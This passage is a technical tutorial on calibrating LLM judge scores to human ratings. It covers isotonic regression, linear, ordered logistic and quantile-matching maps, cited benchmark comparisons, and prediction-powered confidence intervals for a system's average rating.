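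This problem is common because judges often give few scores at one or both ends of the scale. It hardly affects a system's average if only 5% of outputs get a 1, but it matters to a team that uses the judge to find bad outputs. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 33 outputs that the judge scored 1. The team can get them by sampling low-scoring outputs more heavily, as described in the previous section.

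The standard errors in the table are calculated as if the blocks were fixed in advance, although the algorithm chose them using the same ratings. A bootstrap accounts for this if the analyst draws whole tasks with replacement, refits the map to each sample and records how much each calibrated score varies across the refits. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, refit their map this way 2,000 times, which is practical because each fit is fast.

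### Weights, gaps and scores in between

An analyst can fit the same map with scikit-learn, a standard Python library.

```
import numpy as np
from sklearn.isotonic import IsotonicRegression

# One entry per output in the calibration set
g = IsotonicRegression(out_of_bounds="nan")
g.fit(judge, human, sample_weight=weight)

calibrated = g.predict(new_judge)
outside = np.isnan(calibrated)   # scores beyond the fitted range
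```

**Ties.** On a five-point scale, many outputs get the same judge score. Scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression* gives outputs with the same judge score the same calibrated score.

**Weights.** If a team sampled some outputs more heavily than others, each output should count in proportion to the number it stands for. A block's value is then its weighted average, which is the sum of weight times rating divided by the sum of the weights. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) gives this version of the algorithm. When the sampling depends only on the judge's score, the weights change the result of a merge but not the average at any single score. Suppose each output with a judge score of 1 or 2 stands for 5 outputs, and each of the others for 95. The 2s and 3s in the example would then merge to 2.91 instead of 2.98, because the 3s are far more common in the population.

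Weights can also reflect how precise each human reference is. An output with three ratings should get more weight than an output with one, but less than three times as much, because extra ratings reduce rater noise but not the real differences in quality between outputs with the same judge score.

For a raw score between two fitted scores, scikit-learn interpolates linearly. If 3 maps to 2.98 and 4 maps to 3.80, a raw 3.5 becomes 3.39. This is reasonable for a judge that gives fractional scores, if the calibration set also contained them. It is risky if the 3.5 is an average of two runs and the map was fitted to single runs.

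**Scores outside the fitted range.** If the calibration set contained no 1s, the map has no value for a 1, and scikit-learn returns a missing value by default. Its "clip" option uses the nearest fitted value, so a 1 would get the same calibrated score as a 2. Clipping is fairly harmless when the lowest fitted score is 1.3 and the new score is 1.2. With whole-number scores, it could make the worst outputs look better than they are, so it is safer to have people rate some of them and refit the map. An analyst should also count the missing values before averaging, since some software leaves them out without warning.

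### Testing the map on other ratings

The error of 0.72 is too optimistic because it comes from testing the map on the same ratings used to fit it. One way to correct this is to leave out one output at a time, fit the map to the other 99 and predict the missing rating. This raises the mean squared error to 0.79, still well below the raw judge's 1.11. The five outputs that the judge scored 1 account for about 40% of the increase, because each has a large influence on its own prediction.

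A more common version is five-fold cross-validation. The analyst divides the outputs into five parts, keeping all outputs for the same task together, and predicts the ratings in each part with a map fitted to the other four. The final map can then use all the data. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, a study of diagnoses at a South African hospital, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested their maps with five folds, then fitted the final maps to all 330 scores from panels of medical specialists.

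Cross-validation lets a team with few human ratings use every rating for both fitting and testing, though never in the same fit. The team still needs a held-out set if it also uses the results to make choices, such as which judge or prompt to keep. The best of ten options will look better than it is, partly because it was lucky in that sample. If a judge score is rare, such as a 1, the outputs that received it may all fall in the same part, and the map that predicts their human ratings is then fitted without any 1s.

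### Overfitting with finer scores

A map for whole-number scores has at most five values to estimate, but a map for probability-weighted scores can have many more. Consider six outputs:

| Raw score | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Calibrated score | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The algorithm smooths the ratings in the middle, where they are out of order, but copies the single ratings at the two ends. A new output with a raw score of 2.1 would get a 1.0 because one person gave one output a 1. The lowest calibrated score is also biased downward. By the explicit formula, it is the smallest average rating of any group of outputs that starts at the lowest raw score, so random low ratings there pull it down. Random high ratings bias the highest calibrated score upward in the same way. Whole-number judge scores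 reduce both problems if enough outputs receive each score.

The number of ratings needed therefore depends on the kind of score. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide says, based on Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), that isotonic regression does as well as or better than a simple S-shaped curve once there are more than about 1,000 samples. That advice is for classifiers, which give finely graded scores and learn from yes/no outcomes. A judge with five possible scores probably needs fewer ratings. When Subasic and colleagues fitted methods to whole-number scores all at once, increasing the share of available ratings used from 10% to 100% reduced the error by only 4.3%.

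An analyst with a few hundred human ratings and near-continuous judge scores can round the scores before fitting, for example to the nearest half point, and combine any groups that are still very small. Rounding loses some detail, and comparing the rounded and unrounded versions by cross-validation would show whether that detail was helping.

### Where to apply the map

The map should convert each output's score before the scores are averaged. Suppose the judge gives a system a 1 on half of its outputs and a 5 on the other half. The average raw score is 3, which the map would convert to 2.98. Converting each score first gives (2.40 + 4.40)/2 = 3.40. This is the right estimate because people give outputs that the judge scores 1 an average rating of 2.40, and outputs that it scores 5 an average of 4.40. The two results differ because the map is not a straight line.

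For the same reason, calibration can reverse the order of two systems even though it can't reverse the order of two outputs. In the earlier example, system A's scores of 3, 3 and 3 had a higher average than system B's 2, 2 and 4. After calibration, A averages 2.98 and B averages 3.25, because the map gives 2 and 3 the same value and 4 a much higher one. The hospital study by Bassett and colleagues shows small reversals of this kind. Before calibration, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average combined score was 3.28, compared with 3.26 for GPT-5 Mini and 3.25 for o3. Afterwards, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.98 and the other two had 3.99. These gaps are too small to matter, but a large reversal would be worth investigating.

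When the judge scores each output several times, an analyst who fitted the map to five-run averages averages the runs and then applies the map. If the analyst fitted the map to single runs, they apply it to each run and then average the calibrated scores. When several judges score the same outputs, the analyst fits a separate map for each judge.

### One map per criterion or one for the total

If the rubric has several criteria, the analyst can either calibrate the scores for each criterion and then combine them, or combine the raw scores and calibrate the total.

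In a study by Bassett and colleagues, three judges scored every diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four criteria: the accuracy of the diagnosis, the quality of the list of alternative diagnoses, the clinical reasoning and the effect on patient safety. The judges were about a point stricter than the specialists on average. The researchers fitted 12 calibration maps, one for each judge on each criterion, then took a weighted mean of the calibrated scores, with 10% of the weight on the alternative diagnoses and 30% on each of the other criteria.

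Separate maps make sense when a judge is severe on one criterion and lenient on another. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate map for each criterion or rubric, because a shared map averages over the differences between them. Their evidence is indirect. All the methods they tested did badly on BiGGen Bench, a dataset with a different rubric for each task, where one map was used for nine kinds of ability. The tasks may also have been harder to judge.

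Separate maps also let the team change the weights later, for example to make safety count for more, without refitting anything. A map for the total is valid only for the weights it was fitted with. It also has to handle more distinct values, 17 for four equally weighted criteria, with fewer outputs at each. The drawback of separate maps is that people have to rate every criterion.

If the combined score is a weighted mean, the calibrated totals have the same average as the human totals on the calibration set, because each criterion's calibrated average matches its human average. Individual totals can still be off, for example because of the halo effect. The analyst should therefore also compare calibrated totals with human totals on held-out outputs.

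Separate maps work badly with a minimum rule, such as capping the total at the safety score when safety is 1 or 2. With the example's map for safety, even a raw 1 would become 2.40, so the rule would never apply. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because a calibrated safety score is an average over outputs that people rated very differently. It is better to calibrate the total in this case. The analyst applies the minimum rule to both the judge's raw scores and the human ratings, then fits one map between the two totals.

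### When a higher score doesn't mean a better output

Isotonic regression assumes that the average human rating never falls as the judge's score rises. This assumption is fairly weak, because people can still prefer many texts the judge scored 3 to texts it scored 4, as long as the 4s are rated at least as high on average. It is usually reasonable when the judge and the raters follow the same rubric, since the rubric defines a 4 as better than a 3.

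Isotonic regression assumes that human ratings don't decrease, on average, as judge scores increase. This assumption can fail if the judge rewards a feature that people don't. Landesberg and Narayan give the example of flattering responses that score well with a judge but have little value to users. If such responses collect at the top of the scale, people may rate the judge's 5s lower than its 4s.

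Mixing different kinds of task can also break it. Suppose a judge is severe on summaries and lenient on emails:

| | Judge's score 3 | Judge's score 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 25 outputs, average rating 4.0 | 5 outputs, average rating 4.4 |
| Emails | 5 outputs, average rating 2.6 | 25 outputs, average rating 3.0 |
| Both | 30 outputs, average rating 3.77 | 30 outputs, average rating 3.23 |

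Within each kind of task, people prefer the outputs the judge scored 4 to those it scored 3. When summaries and emails are pooled, people seem to prefer the 3s, because most of the 3s are summaries, which people rate higher than emails. A single isotonic map would give all 60 outputs a 3.50, which is too low for nearly every summary and too high for every email on average. Fitting a separate map for each kind of task would solve the problem.

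If the algorithm merges blocks whose averages differ by more than chance can explain, the assumption has failed. In the 100-output example, the averages for the judge's 2s and 3s differ by 0.20 points, with a standard error of 0.26. Chance could easily produce that difference, so merging them is sensible. With the same averages and 25 times as many outputs, the standard error would be about 0.05, and the reversal would almost certainly be real, but the algorithm would still merge the two blocks without warning. The analyst should therefore look at the plain averages before fitting the map, and read some outputs from any large reversal to find out what people disliked.

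In the extreme case, the map gives every output the same score, the average human rating. This happens when human ratings don't rise at all with the judge's scores. Li and colleagues found that calibration collapsed the scores of five of the ten judges to a single value when the judges checked whether answers in one dataset were supported by their sources. Before calibration, these five judges' rank correlations with human ratings were low but positive, between 0.13 and 0.32, so rounding may again have contributed. Such a judge needs a better prompt or a replacement. Scikit-learn can choose between a rising and a falling map by the sign of the rank correlation, but this option would hide the fact that a judge scores backwards.

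If a reversal is real and splitting the tasks doesn't remove it, the map can use information besides the judge's score. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a two-stage version. A smooth curve first predicts the rating from the judge's score and the length of the response, and isotonic regression then maps the rank of that prediction to the rating. The average calibrated score still matches the average rating on the calibration set, but calibrated scores can fall as the judge's score rises. Two responses with the same judge score can get different calibrated scores if one is much longer. In their tests on about 5,000 chatbot prompts, including length made system rankings more accurate. Those tests used GPT-5's scores in place of human ratings, so they don't show how much length would help predict human ratings.

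## Choosing between isotonic regression and other mappings

Isotonic regression assumes only that the average human rating never falls as the judge's score rises. Some calibration maps assume more, so they can work with fewer human ratings. Others use information besides the judge's score, or are fitted to match the spread of human ratings instead of predicting each one.

### Adding a constant or fitting a line

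The simplest map adds the same number to every score. The best constant is the average human rating minus the average judge score, which is 3.38 − 3.25 = 0.13 for the 100 outputs. This map is suitable when the judge is equally severe at every point of the scale, as with the paralegal's five summaries, where the judge was always four points too low. In the 100-output table, the judge is too severe at the bottom of the scale and too lenient at the top, and no single constant can correct both. Adding 0.13 reduces the squared error only from 1.11 to 1.09, and it raises the mean absolute error from 0.77 to 0.81 because the 39 scores that had matched the human rating are now off by 0.13.

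A constant is appealing because a team can estimate it from very few ratings. The differences between the human ratings and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.05, so the constant has a standard error of 0.21 with 25 ratings and 0.10 with 100. A shift of 0.13 could therefore easily be due to chance.

A straight line is fitted with a slope and an intercept. The least-squares slope is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores, or 0.505/1.0875 = 0.464. The line is 1.87 + 0.464 × score, which turns a 1 into 2.34 and a 5 into 4.19. A line can correct scores that are too spread out or too low, but it assumes that each one-point step in the judge's score matches the same change in human rating. In the example, people rate the texts the judge scored 2 and 3 about equally, and those it scored 4 almost a point higher. The line can't fit these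 uneven steps, and its squared error is 0.78, compared with 0.72 for isotonic regression.

Both errors were measured on the data used for fitting, which favours isotonic regression because it is more flexible than a line. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives errors of 0.81 for the line and 0.79 for isotonic regression, so most of the difference disappears.

A rough calculation shows how many ratings isotonic regression needs before it predicts better than the line. Each fitted number adds about 0.72/n to the expected squared error on new outputs, where n is the number of ratings and 0.72 is the variance that the judge's score can't explain. The line has two fitted numbers and the isotonic map has four, one for each block, so the isotonic map adds an extra 2 × 0.72/n. The line adds 0.06 because it has the wrong shape. The two amounts are equal at 24 ratings. The 0.06 is probably too high,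 since isotonic regression fits some of the noise in this sample, so the real threshold may be closer to 50. If the relationship were nearly straight and the line's shape added only 0.01, the threshold would be about 144.

Linear maps are common in practice. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) fitted one with a small number of human ratings per task and reported an average improvement of 142% across 29 tasks. An improvement that large is probably due as much to the uncalibrated judges' poor performance as to the map.

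### Ordered categories

An ordered logistic model predicts the probability of each human rating. Like Howcroft and Rieser, it treats quality as a continuous line divided by thresholds, four of them for a five-point scale. The judge's score determines where an output sits on the line, and the model allows for random variation around that position:

P(rating ≤ k) = 1/(1 + exp(b × score − tₖ))

Here t₁ to t₄ are the thresholds, and b is how far one extra point from the judge moves an output along the line. Suppose an output is at 0 and the thresholds are at −3, −1, 0.5 and 3. The probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 are then 0.05, 0.22, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.05, with an average rating of 3.11. If the output moves up by one unit, the probabilities become 0.02, 0.10, 0.26, 0.50 and 0.12, and the average rises to 3.60.

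The average always stays between 1 and 5, whereas a line can go outside that range. The probabilities can also be used directly, for example to estimate the chance that a person would give a 4 or higher. The main assumption is that each extra point from the judge moves an output the same distance, so the model can't represent a pattern in which people rate the judge's 2s and 3s equally and its 4s much higher.

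### Borrowing strength from other rubrics

A new rubric may have only five or ten human ratings, too few to fit even a line reliably. A hierarchical Bayesian model fits a line for each rubric, but on the assumption that slopes and intercepts are similar across rubrics. Suppose the slopes of earlier rubrics average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the new rubric's own ratings give a slope of 1.1, with a standard error of 0.3. The model weights each figure by one over its squared uncertainty, so the new estimate gets a tenth of the weight and the combined slope is 0.56. With more ratings, the new rubric's own estimate gets more weight.

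*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) describes such a model and suggests using the slope as an alarm. If the probability that the slope is below 0.3 exceeds 5%, the team should investigate the judge's prompt, because no correction will help much. In the 100-output example, the slope is 0.46 with a standard error of 0.09, so the probability is about 3%, below the threshold. The team should interpret the alarm with some care, because the slope also depends on how widely the judge spreads its scores. A judge whose scores are twice as spread out as another's has half the slope, even if the two order outputs equally well.

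Morandi's experiment compared a Bayesian line with a neural ODE, a small neural network that moves each score gradually to a new value and can fit any smooth curve. It used one rubric, so it did not test the sharing between rubrics. The reference scores came from GPT-4, and there were no human ratings. A formula generated the judge's scores from the reference scores by making them lower and less spread out, then adding a bend and random noise. The table shows the results on 200 held-out items. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the calibrated scores and the reference scores, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

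| Map | Ratings used for fitting | Mean absolute error | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural ODE | 100 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural ODE | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

Morandi concludes that the line is the better choice with 100 ratings and the neural ODE with 1,500. The evidence for the line with 100 ratings is weak. The neural ODE had the lower absolute error there, so the case for the line depends on its divergence of 0.031, which came from a single random split. When Morandi repeated the experiment with the line 50 times, the divergence averaged 0.060, about the same as the neural ODE's 0.058 from a single run.

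The more reliable finding is that the line barely improved beyond 100 ratings. Over the 50 repeats, its absolute error was 0.387 with 100 ratings and 0.384 with 1,500. More ratings make the estimate of a line more precise, but they can't make it fit a curved relationship, as isotonic regression can. Morandi did not include isotonic regression.

### Matching the two distributions

Quantile matching ignores which human rating belongs to which output. It ranks all the judge's scores and all the human ratings separately, then replaces each judge score with the human rating at the same position. If F(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j, and G is the same share for human ratings, then

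g(j) = the lowest rating h for which G(h) ≥ F(j)

Educational testers have long used this method, which they call equipercentile equating, to convert scores between versions of an exam. It assumes the judge and the raters rank outputs in the same order. If they don't, the calibrated scores can have the same distribution as human ratings and still be wrong for most individual outputs.

Ties cause problems on a five-point scale. In the 100-output table, 25% of the judge's scores are 2 or lower, while 18% of the human ratings are 2 or lower and 50% are 3 or lower, so the formula changes a 2 to a 3. It also changes 3s to 4s and 4s to 5s. Together, these changes raise the average from 3.25 to 4.10, far above the human average of 3.38. The judge gives 90 outputs a 4 or lower and people give 89 a 4 or lower, so a difference of one output turns all thirty-five of the judge's 4s into 5s.

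The problem arises because F(j) gives the highest position in a group of tied scores. The judge's 2s occupy positions 6 to 25, but the formula places them all at position 25. The usual remedy is to use the middle of the group, which is 15% for the 2s, where the human rating is also a 2. Using midpoints leaves all five scores in the example unchanged.

Neither version can reproduce the human distribution exactly, because every output with the same judge score gets the same calibrated score. An analyst could match the human distribution by turning seven randomly chosen 2s into 3s, and so on up the scale, but then two outputs with the same judge score could get different calibrated scores. Finely graded judge scores produce few ties, so the problem mostly disappears.

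The next table compares the maps on the 100 outputs. The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between the calibrated scores and the human ratings after sorting each set from lowest to highest and pairing them in order.

| | Constant | Line | Quantile matching, ordinary | Quantile matching, mid-point | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's 1 becomes | 1.13 | 2.34 | 1 | 1 | 2.40 |
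| Judge's 2 becomes | 2.13 | 2.80 | 3 | 2 | 2.98 |
| Judge's 3 becomes | 3.13 | 3.26 | 4 | 3 | 2.98 |
| Judge's 4 becomes | 4.13 | 3.73 | 5 | 4 | 3.80 |
| Judge's 5 becomes | 5.13 | 4.19 | 5 | 5 | 4.40 |
| Average | 3.38 | 3.38 | 4.10 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Mean squared error | 1.09 | 0.78 | 1.72 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.81 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Distance between distributions | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

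Isotonic regression has the lowest errors for individual outputs, but its calibrated scores are distributed less like human ratings than the raw scores were. The distance between the raw and human distributions is 0.13, the same as with mid-point quantile matching. This is expected because the best prediction for an uncertain rating is an average, and averages lie closer together than the ratings themselves. A team has to choose between accurate predictions and a realistic distribution, because one set of scores usually can't provide both.

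### Using the judge's reasons

Every mapping discussed so far gives the same calibrated score to two outputs with the same judge score. The judge's written explanation could help separate them, since a 3 for "one unclear sentence" may deserve a higher calibrated score than a 3 for "misses the main point".

*Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) turns each of the judge's explanations into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing its content. The least-squares version predicts the human rating as a weighted sum of those numbers and the judge's score. With so many weights, an ordinary regression would fit noise, so the paper adds a penalty on large weights and sets its strength by cross-validation. The multinomial version predicts which rating is most likely, using the judge's probabilities for each score instead of a single score.

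They tested both on HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness ratings, fitting the models to about 2,030 human ratings. The table shows the results with the small Prometheus 7B as the judge.

| | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Exact matches | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 2.232 | 1.039 | 35.5% | 0.197 |
| Least-squares version | 1.431 | 0.967 | 29.1% | 0.295 |
| Multinomial version | 1.657 | 1.068 | 41.6% | 0.171 |
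| Fine-tuned judge | 2.133 | 0.923 | 43.7% | 0.336 |

Each version did best on the measure it was built for. The least-squares version had the lowest squared error but fewer exact matches than the raw judge, and the multinomial version had more exact matches but a lower correlation. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the multinomial version matched 41.9% of ratings exactly, but its correlation with human ratings was only 0.02. It probably gave most outputs one of the common ratings, regardless of what the judge had written.

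The explanations may have contributed less than these results suggest. Sahoo and colleagues' main comparisons did not include a line fitted to the score alone. Such a line has a squared error of (1 − r²) times the variance of the human ratings, where r is the correlation between the raw judge's scores and those ratings. The published figures imply a variance of about 1.5, so a line would have had a squared error of roughly 1.4 to 1.5. Most of the fall from 2.232 to 1.431 therefore seems to come from correcting the level and spread of the judge's scores. The explanations do seem to have improved the correlation, which a line can't change.

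That improvement isn't guaranteed either. On a second dataset of summaries that people rated from 1 to 7, the least-squares version hardly changed Prometheus's correlation (0.317 before and 0.323 after) and lowered Llama's from 0.277 to 0.225. A mapping that uses more than the score can reorder outputs, which can raise or lower the correlation.

Training this method took less than a tenth as long as fine-tuning, and computing the embedding added about 25% to the time the judge needed to write its explanation. The least-squares version had lower squared error than the raw judges even with only 86 ratings on the summaries and 203 on HelpSteer2. The published version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), also compares the method with TRACT, which fine-tunes judges to give numerical scores, and describes the results as competitive. The judges in the 2025 version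 are old and small, and a better judge's explanations may add less to its scores.

A simpler option is to ask the judge for several rubric scores in one call and predict the human rating from all of them. *SAJA* (2026) reports that this raised the rank correlation on SummEval from 0.60 with one score to 0.74. The scores add only a few weights, far fewer than an embedding would.

### Using the length and style of the output

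The Bridge method, from *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, extends the ordered logistic model. It assumes that the judge responds partly to the same quality that people see and partly to other features, such as length. The method works in three steps:

1. Estimate the judge's probability for each possible rating, either from token probabilities or from 50 repeated runs.
2. Convert those probabilities into a single position on a continuous line.
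3. Fit an ordered logistic model that predicts the human rating from this position and, optionally, from features of the output.

The researchers tested six judges on BiGGen Bench, which has five-point ratings, and on pairwise choices from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the model to between 20 and 320 human labels, ten times at each sample size. Even without extra features, the model beat the raw judges on accuracy and on the quality of the predicted probabilities, and did at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities. Adding features such as length improved the predictions only a little further.

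The features were more useful for showing how the judges differed from people. On both datasets, all six judges gave longer responses lower scores than people did, which contradicts the common belief that AI judges favour long answers. Marking down long responses would have moved these judges' scores further from the human ratings. The team should therefore estimate the effect of length from its own ratings, as in Bridge and the two-stage map by Landesberg and Narayan.

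### Comparing 17 methods on five-point ratings

The broadest of these comparisons is the November 2026 study by Subasic and colleagues. They tested four judges (GPT-5, Kimi K3 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B) on five datasets of summaries, chatbot answers and longer conversations. They held out 30% of each dataset for testing and ran every setup three times. The table shows the median results for nine of the 17 methods. The raw figures are derived from the reported percentage improvements.

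| Method | Mean absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact matches | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | about 0.77 | about 0.37 | about 42% | – |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% | 1 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% | 2 |
| Average of nearest scores | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% | 3 |
| Quantile matching on the judge's whole distribution | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% | 6 |
| Neural ODE | 0.55 | 0.35 | 54% | 8 |
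| Straight line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% | 9 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% | 12 |
| S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% | 16 |
| Line fitted to the two distributions | 0.67 | 0.32 | 47% | 17 |

Dawid–Skene estimates how often the judge gives each score to outputs of each true quality, then uses those rates to infer an output's likely quality from its score. "Average of nearest scores" predicts an output's human rating by averaging the human ratings of the outputs with the most similar judge scores.

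Isotonic regression reduced the absolute error by 26% and tied for the most exact matches. It ranked low mainly because its distance between distributions was 8.6% worse than the raw judge's. The 100-output example shows the same pattern. The comparison also didn't measure squared error, which isotonic regression minimises. To minimise absolute error, a map should use medians instead of means. In the example, mapping the judge's scores of 1 to 5 to 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 gives an absolute error of 0.62, slightly below isotonic regression's 0.65.

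The way the researchers fitted the methods may also have affected the ranking. They fitted five methods, including isotonic regression, once to all the available ratings. They updated the other 12 as ratings arrived and tested them at many points. Eleven of those 12 took the top 11 places. One of the paper's charts shows each method at its best point, and if the ranking does too, the 12 had many chances to do well and the other five had one. Subasic and colleagues report that quantile matching was still ahead of isotonic regression after both had used all the ratings. The gap was probably small, since the average error was 0.61 for quantile matching and 0.63 for the best of the five methods fitted once.

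The paper's text also doesn't match its full table in several places. The conclusion gives the number of methods as 15, but the table lists 17. Quantile matching comes first in 11 of 15 combinations of dataset and measure according to the text, but in only seven according to the table. Dawid–Skene is sixth in the text and second in the table. Platt scaling never finishes last according to the text, but does so five times in the table. The methods' error values are more useful than their ranks, and most of the methods are within 0.05 points of each other.

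Quantile matching may therefore be a good choice, but it isn't clearly better than isotonic regression for predicting individual ratings. Anyone who tries it on whole-number scores should check how the software handles ties, because the paper's formula is the ordinary one that raised the average to 4.10 in the 100-output example.

The dataset made more difference than the method. On BiGGen Bench, which has a separate rubric for each task, no method came within 5% of the average error of the methods fitted once across all five datasets, however many ratings it used. Bridge still improved on the raw judges there.

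Calibration also brought the error of some cheaper judges closer to GPT-5's. GPT-OSS-20b had a clearly higher error than GPT-5 before calibration, but averaged over all the methods, calibration shrank the gap by 84%, to 0.023 points. The smallest models gained less relative to GPT-5, and Qwen3.5-2B fell further behind it.

### How many ratings are enough

Subasic and colleagues found that using ten times as many ratings reduced error by only 4.3% on average across the methods fitted once. They don't give the smaller number of ratings, but their totals suggest roughly 60 to 175 for each judge and criterion. Most of the benefit of calibration therefore came from the first hundred or so ratings.

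The researchers also tested rules for deciding when to stop collecting ratings. Two stopped collection after 100 or 200 ratings, and the other five stopped it when the error seemed to have levelled off.

| Rule | Error compared with the best point in the run | Error compared with using all the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 100 | about 9% higher | about 2% higher |
| Stop at 200 | 5–6% higher | about equal |

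All five adaptive rules did worse at the median than this fixed number. One rule sometimes stopped so early or so late that the error was more than 12 times the error at the best stopping point. A fixed number is also simpler and removes the temptation to stop when the results look good.

These figures don't cover isotonic regression, because the stopping rules applied only to methods that were updated as ratings arrived. They also give the average error over all outputs, so they don't show how many ratings a team needs for rare scores such as 1s.

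### Evidence from emotion labels and panels of judges

Isotonic regression did better in a study of emotions, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026). Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues asked four models to label 2,000 Reddit comments with one of 28 categories, such as gratitude or annoyance, 40 times each. They compared the share of responses in each category with the share of people who chose it. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical shares and at most 1. All calibrated figures come from five-fold cross-validation.

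| Method | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.584 | 0.453 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.546 | 0.562 | 0.572 | 0.449 |
| Constant correction per emotion | 0.505 | 0.559 | 0.518 | 0.487 |
| Isotonic regression per emotion | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression was the best method for three models but made Qwen3-8B slightly worse. That model had the smallest gap before calibration, so calibration had less to correct and a greater risk of adding noise.

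This is only indirect evidence about 1-to-5 scores. Emotions have no order, so Inoshita and colleagues had to fit 28 separate curves and rescale the results to add up to 1. The study does support the more general point that a flexible curve can beat a constant when there are plenty of labels. It also supports comparing calibrated scores with raw ones on held-out data, because calibration can do harm.

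*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) addresses a problem even further from 1-to-5 scoring. It estimates the probability that a panel of 38 to 174 judges and reward models chose correctly between two responses. It compares several calibration methods, including isotonic regression, but uses beta calibration for the main results. Beta calibration fits a smooth curve with three parameters, and here a penalty pulls the curve towards leaving the probabilities unchanged.

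A smooth curve has a particular advantage for probabilities. If every low-scoring answer in the calibration set is wrong, isotonic regression gives similar answers a probability of exactly 0 of being correct, and log loss becomes infinite as soon as one of them is correct. With 1-to-5 ratings and squared error, an unlucky group of answers at the end of the scale increases the error much less. Li's results therefore give little reason to avoid isotonic regression for rubric scores.

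### Which map to use

The table gives a starting point for a team that wants to predict individual ratings or their average. The boundaries are approximate, and no study has tested them directly.

| Human ratings | Whole-number judge scores | Finely graded judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | A constant, or a line that borrows from similar rubrics | The same |
| 50 to 200 | A line or isotonic regression, whichever does better in cross-validation | A line or an ordered logistic model |
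| 200 to 1,000 | Isotonic regression | An ordered logistic model, or isotonic regression on grouped scores |
| Over 1,000 | Isotonic regression | Isotonic regression |

A team should count the ratings separately for each criterion and each kind of task, since each needs its own mapping. If the candidate mappings are nearly tied in cross-validation, it makes sense to choose the simpler one.

A different goal may call for a different mapping. An ordered logistic model is better for estimating how likely each rating is, because an average of 3.4 doesn't show how often people would give a 2. Quantile matching with mid-point shares suits a team that wants the overall distribution of scores to resemble that of human ratings, for example to chart how many outputs are at each level. A team that needs to rank individual outputs better should try adding rubric scores or the judge's explanation, preferably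 with several hundred ratings. These methods can also make the ranking worse, so the team should check it on held-out outputs.

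## Estimating a system's average human rating, with a confidence interval

A team often needs only an estimate of the average rating people would give a system's outputs, and of how far off that estimate could be, not a calibrated score for each output. Usually people have rated a few hundred outputs, and the judge has scored thousands more.

Suppose the 100 outputs in the running example were drawn at random from 1,000 outputs of one system, and the judge has now scored the other 900. Of those 900, 6% received a score of 1, 22% a score of 2, 31% a score of 3, 32% a score of 4 and 9% a score of 5.

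### A narrow interval around the wrong number

The judge's average score for the 900 outputs is 3.16, with a standard deviation of 1.06. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 900 gives a standard error of 0.035, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 3.09 to 3.23. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and its coverage is the percentage of samples in which it actually does.

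This is a good interval for the judge's average score, but it doesn't account for the difference between the judge's scores and human ratings. Scoring more outputs narrows the interval without moving it towards the human average. With 90,000 outputs, it would extend only 0.007 points on either side of the judge's average, but it would still be centered on the wrong value if the judge is biased.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, measured how often such intervals miss the true value. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the 90% intervals from raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits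 of the data. In another combination, coverage was almost perfect because the judge's errors happened to cancel out. Similarly, Landesberg and Narayan's 95% intervals on raw scores missed the true value in all 50 runs.

### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the rated outputs to estimate the judge's mean bias and subtracts it from the judge's average on the unrated ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate as

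average judge score on unrated outputs − average of (judge score − human rating) on rated outputs

In the example this is 3.16 − (3.25 − 3.38) = 3.29. The two parts come from separate outputs, so their variances add up. With n rated outputs and N unrated ones,

standard error = √( V(judge − human)/n + V(judge)/N )

This gives √(1.09/100 + 1.11/900) = 0.110, and a 95% interval from 3.07 to 3.51.

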